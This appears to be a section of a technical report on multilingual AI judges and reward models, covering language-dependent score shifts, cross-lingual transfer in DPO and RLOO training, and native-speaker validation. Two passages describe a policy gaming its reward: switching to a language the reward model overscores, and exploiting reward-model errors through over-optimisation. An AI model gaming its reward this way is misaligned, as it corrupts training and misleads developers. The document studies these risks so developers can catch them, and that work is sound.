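Newer AI judges seem less sensitive to language, at least when the question is about facts. Laskar and colleagues had models compare answers about images and charts, and included Kazakh as a low-resource language. In one pair about a photograph of a dog tied to a bench, the worse answer describes an inscription on the bench that isn't there. On the photograph questions, GPT-5 chose correctly 81.7% of the time in English and 80.6% in Kazakh. This is good evidence that AI judges don't always fail in small languages. But Gemini 3 Pro had translated all the answers from English, and the made-up inscription is just as wrong in any language. The test didn't measure whether the Kazakh was natural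 or polite.

### Higher scores for languages with less data

A judge can rank answers correctly within each language and still score some languages higher than others. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts and answers in 23 languages to four AI judges and four reward models. On a 1-to-5 scale, the judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, and English, French and Italian some of the lowest. For the reward models, a language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of web pages in Common Crawl, so languages with less data tended to score higher.

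Zhou and colleagues found that the models scored text higher in languages where they were less certain about it, although one might expect the opposite. Controlling for uncertainty didn't eliminate the effect of language on scores, and within a single language, harder answers didn't consistently score higher, so the cause remains partly unexplained.

The shift affects both answers in a pair, so it can't be detected from accuracy on pairs, but it becomes visible when a developer uses one cut-off for every language. On safety questions, the same Skywork reward model that failed in Bodo ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but at a single cut-off it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One question assumed that free speech leads to hate speech. The answer that agreed with this assumption scored −4.51 in English and was filtered out,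 but its Ukrainian version scored 3.57 and passed.

For RLHF, a constant shift is harmless as long as every answer to a prompt is in the same language. If the policy can switch languages, the shift rewards switching to the language that scores higher. Suppose a reward model scores answers in another language one point too high, and the starting model uses that language for 1% of its answers. With β at 0.2, the ideal policy would use it for 60%. A developer can prevent this by checking the language of each answer before counting its reward.

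Subtracting each language's average score reduced the difference in acceptance rates by 60.9%. Some of the difference remained because scores also vary more in some languages than in others. Text that mixes languages creates another problem. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a language detector labelled 44% of the texts as English. Applying the lower English cut-off to these texts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

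Such a correction would not have helped with Bodo, because the reward model ranked the answers in the wrong order. A developer who sees high scores in a new language has to check whether the model can rank answers in that language at all before rescaling the scores.

### Relying on transfer within the policy

The most convenient option is to train the policy on preferences in a few large languages and hope that other languages improve too. Dang and colleagues tested this in 2024 with Aya 23 8B, a model for 23 languages. They trained it on about 50,000 prompts, either all in English or split equally among English, German, Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese, and measured how it did in the remaining languages.

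They also compared two training methods. The offline method, DPO, used the ready-made pairs from Command and Command R+. The online method was a form of reinforcement learning called RLOO, in which the policy writes two answers to each prompt during training and learns from the difference between their rewards. GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with the original Aya's and could rate them as tied, so a model with a win rate below 50% can still have won more often than it lost.

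| Preference training | Method | Wins in unseen languages | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | offline (DPO) | 42.9% | 40.9% |
| English only | online (RLOO) | 46.3% | 39.3% |
| Five languages | offline (DPO) | 43.3% | 39.5% |
| Five languages | online (RLOO) | 54.9% | 35.5% |

English-only training helped a little, and adding four languages helped much more, but only with online training. The averages aren't strictly comparable, because they cover 22 languages for English-only training and 18 for the five-language mixture. Over all 23 languages, however, the online win rate rose by a similar amount, from 46.4% to 54.4%. The English win rate also rose, from 47.5% to 55.5%, even though the mixture had a fifth as many English prompts.

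The policy wrote its own answers in online training, so the online result doesn't depend on the translated answers that made up half of each non-English pair. The prompts were in five languages, but one reward model scored all the answers, and no annotators in any of those languages supplied new preferences. The experiment therefore shows the value of varied prompts more than that of varied human judgement.

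It also doesn't settle whether online training is better, because the offline model learned from other models' answers, with translations mostly labeled as the worse choice, while the online model learned from its own. Zhang and colleagues later compared the two approaches in Danish using the policy's own answers for both. The offline version gained about 0.6 points, and the online version stayed within 0.2 points of its starting score. This result is only suggestive, since they tested one language and gave the online version fewer answers per prompt. The experiments fit the earlier evidence that a model which already writes well gains most from comparisons of its own answers, whether it writes them before or during training.

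Adding more languages or prompts did not always improve results. Online training with all 23 languages and the same number of prompts gave a win rate of 54.0%. With 230,000 prompts the win rate was 53.4%, and the model got much worse after half a pass through the data. Dang and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, because more languages gave the policy more reward-model errors to exploit. The larger dataset did help DPO, raising its win rate from 47.0% to 50.2%.

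The choice of languages is the most important limitation for a low-resource language. Most of the 23 are not low-resource, and Aya had seen all of them in pretraining and SFT. The "unseen" languages were left out of only the final stage. The 200 test prompts, mostly machine translations, avoided references to particular cultures or places, so the test could hardly reveal a wrong local fact or a misjudged custom.

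CroCo gives newer evidence of the same kind. DPO on English alone improved EuroLLM's scores in four of six other languages, as the table above shows. After training on seven languages, the model also gained 0.2 to 0.5 points in Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish, which were not among the seven. These gains are small, and EuroLLM had probably seen all three languages in pretraining.

*GRPO Beyond English* (2026), a study of reasoning, suggests that transfer is less complete in languages with less data. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues trained nine models separately in eleven languages on problems whose answers a program could check. The table shows the average gain, in percentage points, on new problems of the same types.

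| Language tested | Trained in that language | Trained in the best other language | Trained in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 25.6 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 21.8 |
| Telugu | 31.2 | 23.1 (Bengali) | 18.9 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 17.3 |

French speakers would have lost almost nothing if the developer had used Spanish problems instead of French ones. Swahili speakers would have lost more than a third of the gain, even with the best substitute language. But the rewards were based on correct answers, not human preferences. The models also got a bonus for reasoning in English, so the Swahili data may mainly have taught them to understand Swahili questions. On types of problem not seen in training, the gains were smaller and the training language often mattered less. Bengali scores, for example, rose by 9.2 points after training in Bengali and 9.1 after training in Thai.

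Preferences might depend on the language more than arithmetic does, because they involve tone and politeness, which arithmetic doesn't. They might depend on it less if people mostly want a relevant and well-organised answer. The reasoning results can't show which is true.

### Checking a substitute with native labels

A small number of judgements from native speakers can show whether a borrowed reward model or judge works in a particular language. With 300 comparisons, a measured accuracy of 65% has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is enough to distinguish it from guessing. Collecting these comparisons would take 20 hours at the 15 an hour assumed for the 1,000-hour budget.

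The answers should come from the policy the developer wants to train, and the prompts from speakers of the language. A translated test would leave out most of the cases where the substitutes are likely to fail. The organisers could divide the 300 pairs equally between fluency, politeness, local facts and safety, although the margin of error for each group of 75 would then be about 11 points. If the judge did well on facts and safety but poorly on politeness, speakers could spend their remaining hours comparing letters and requests, and leave the other pairs to the judge.
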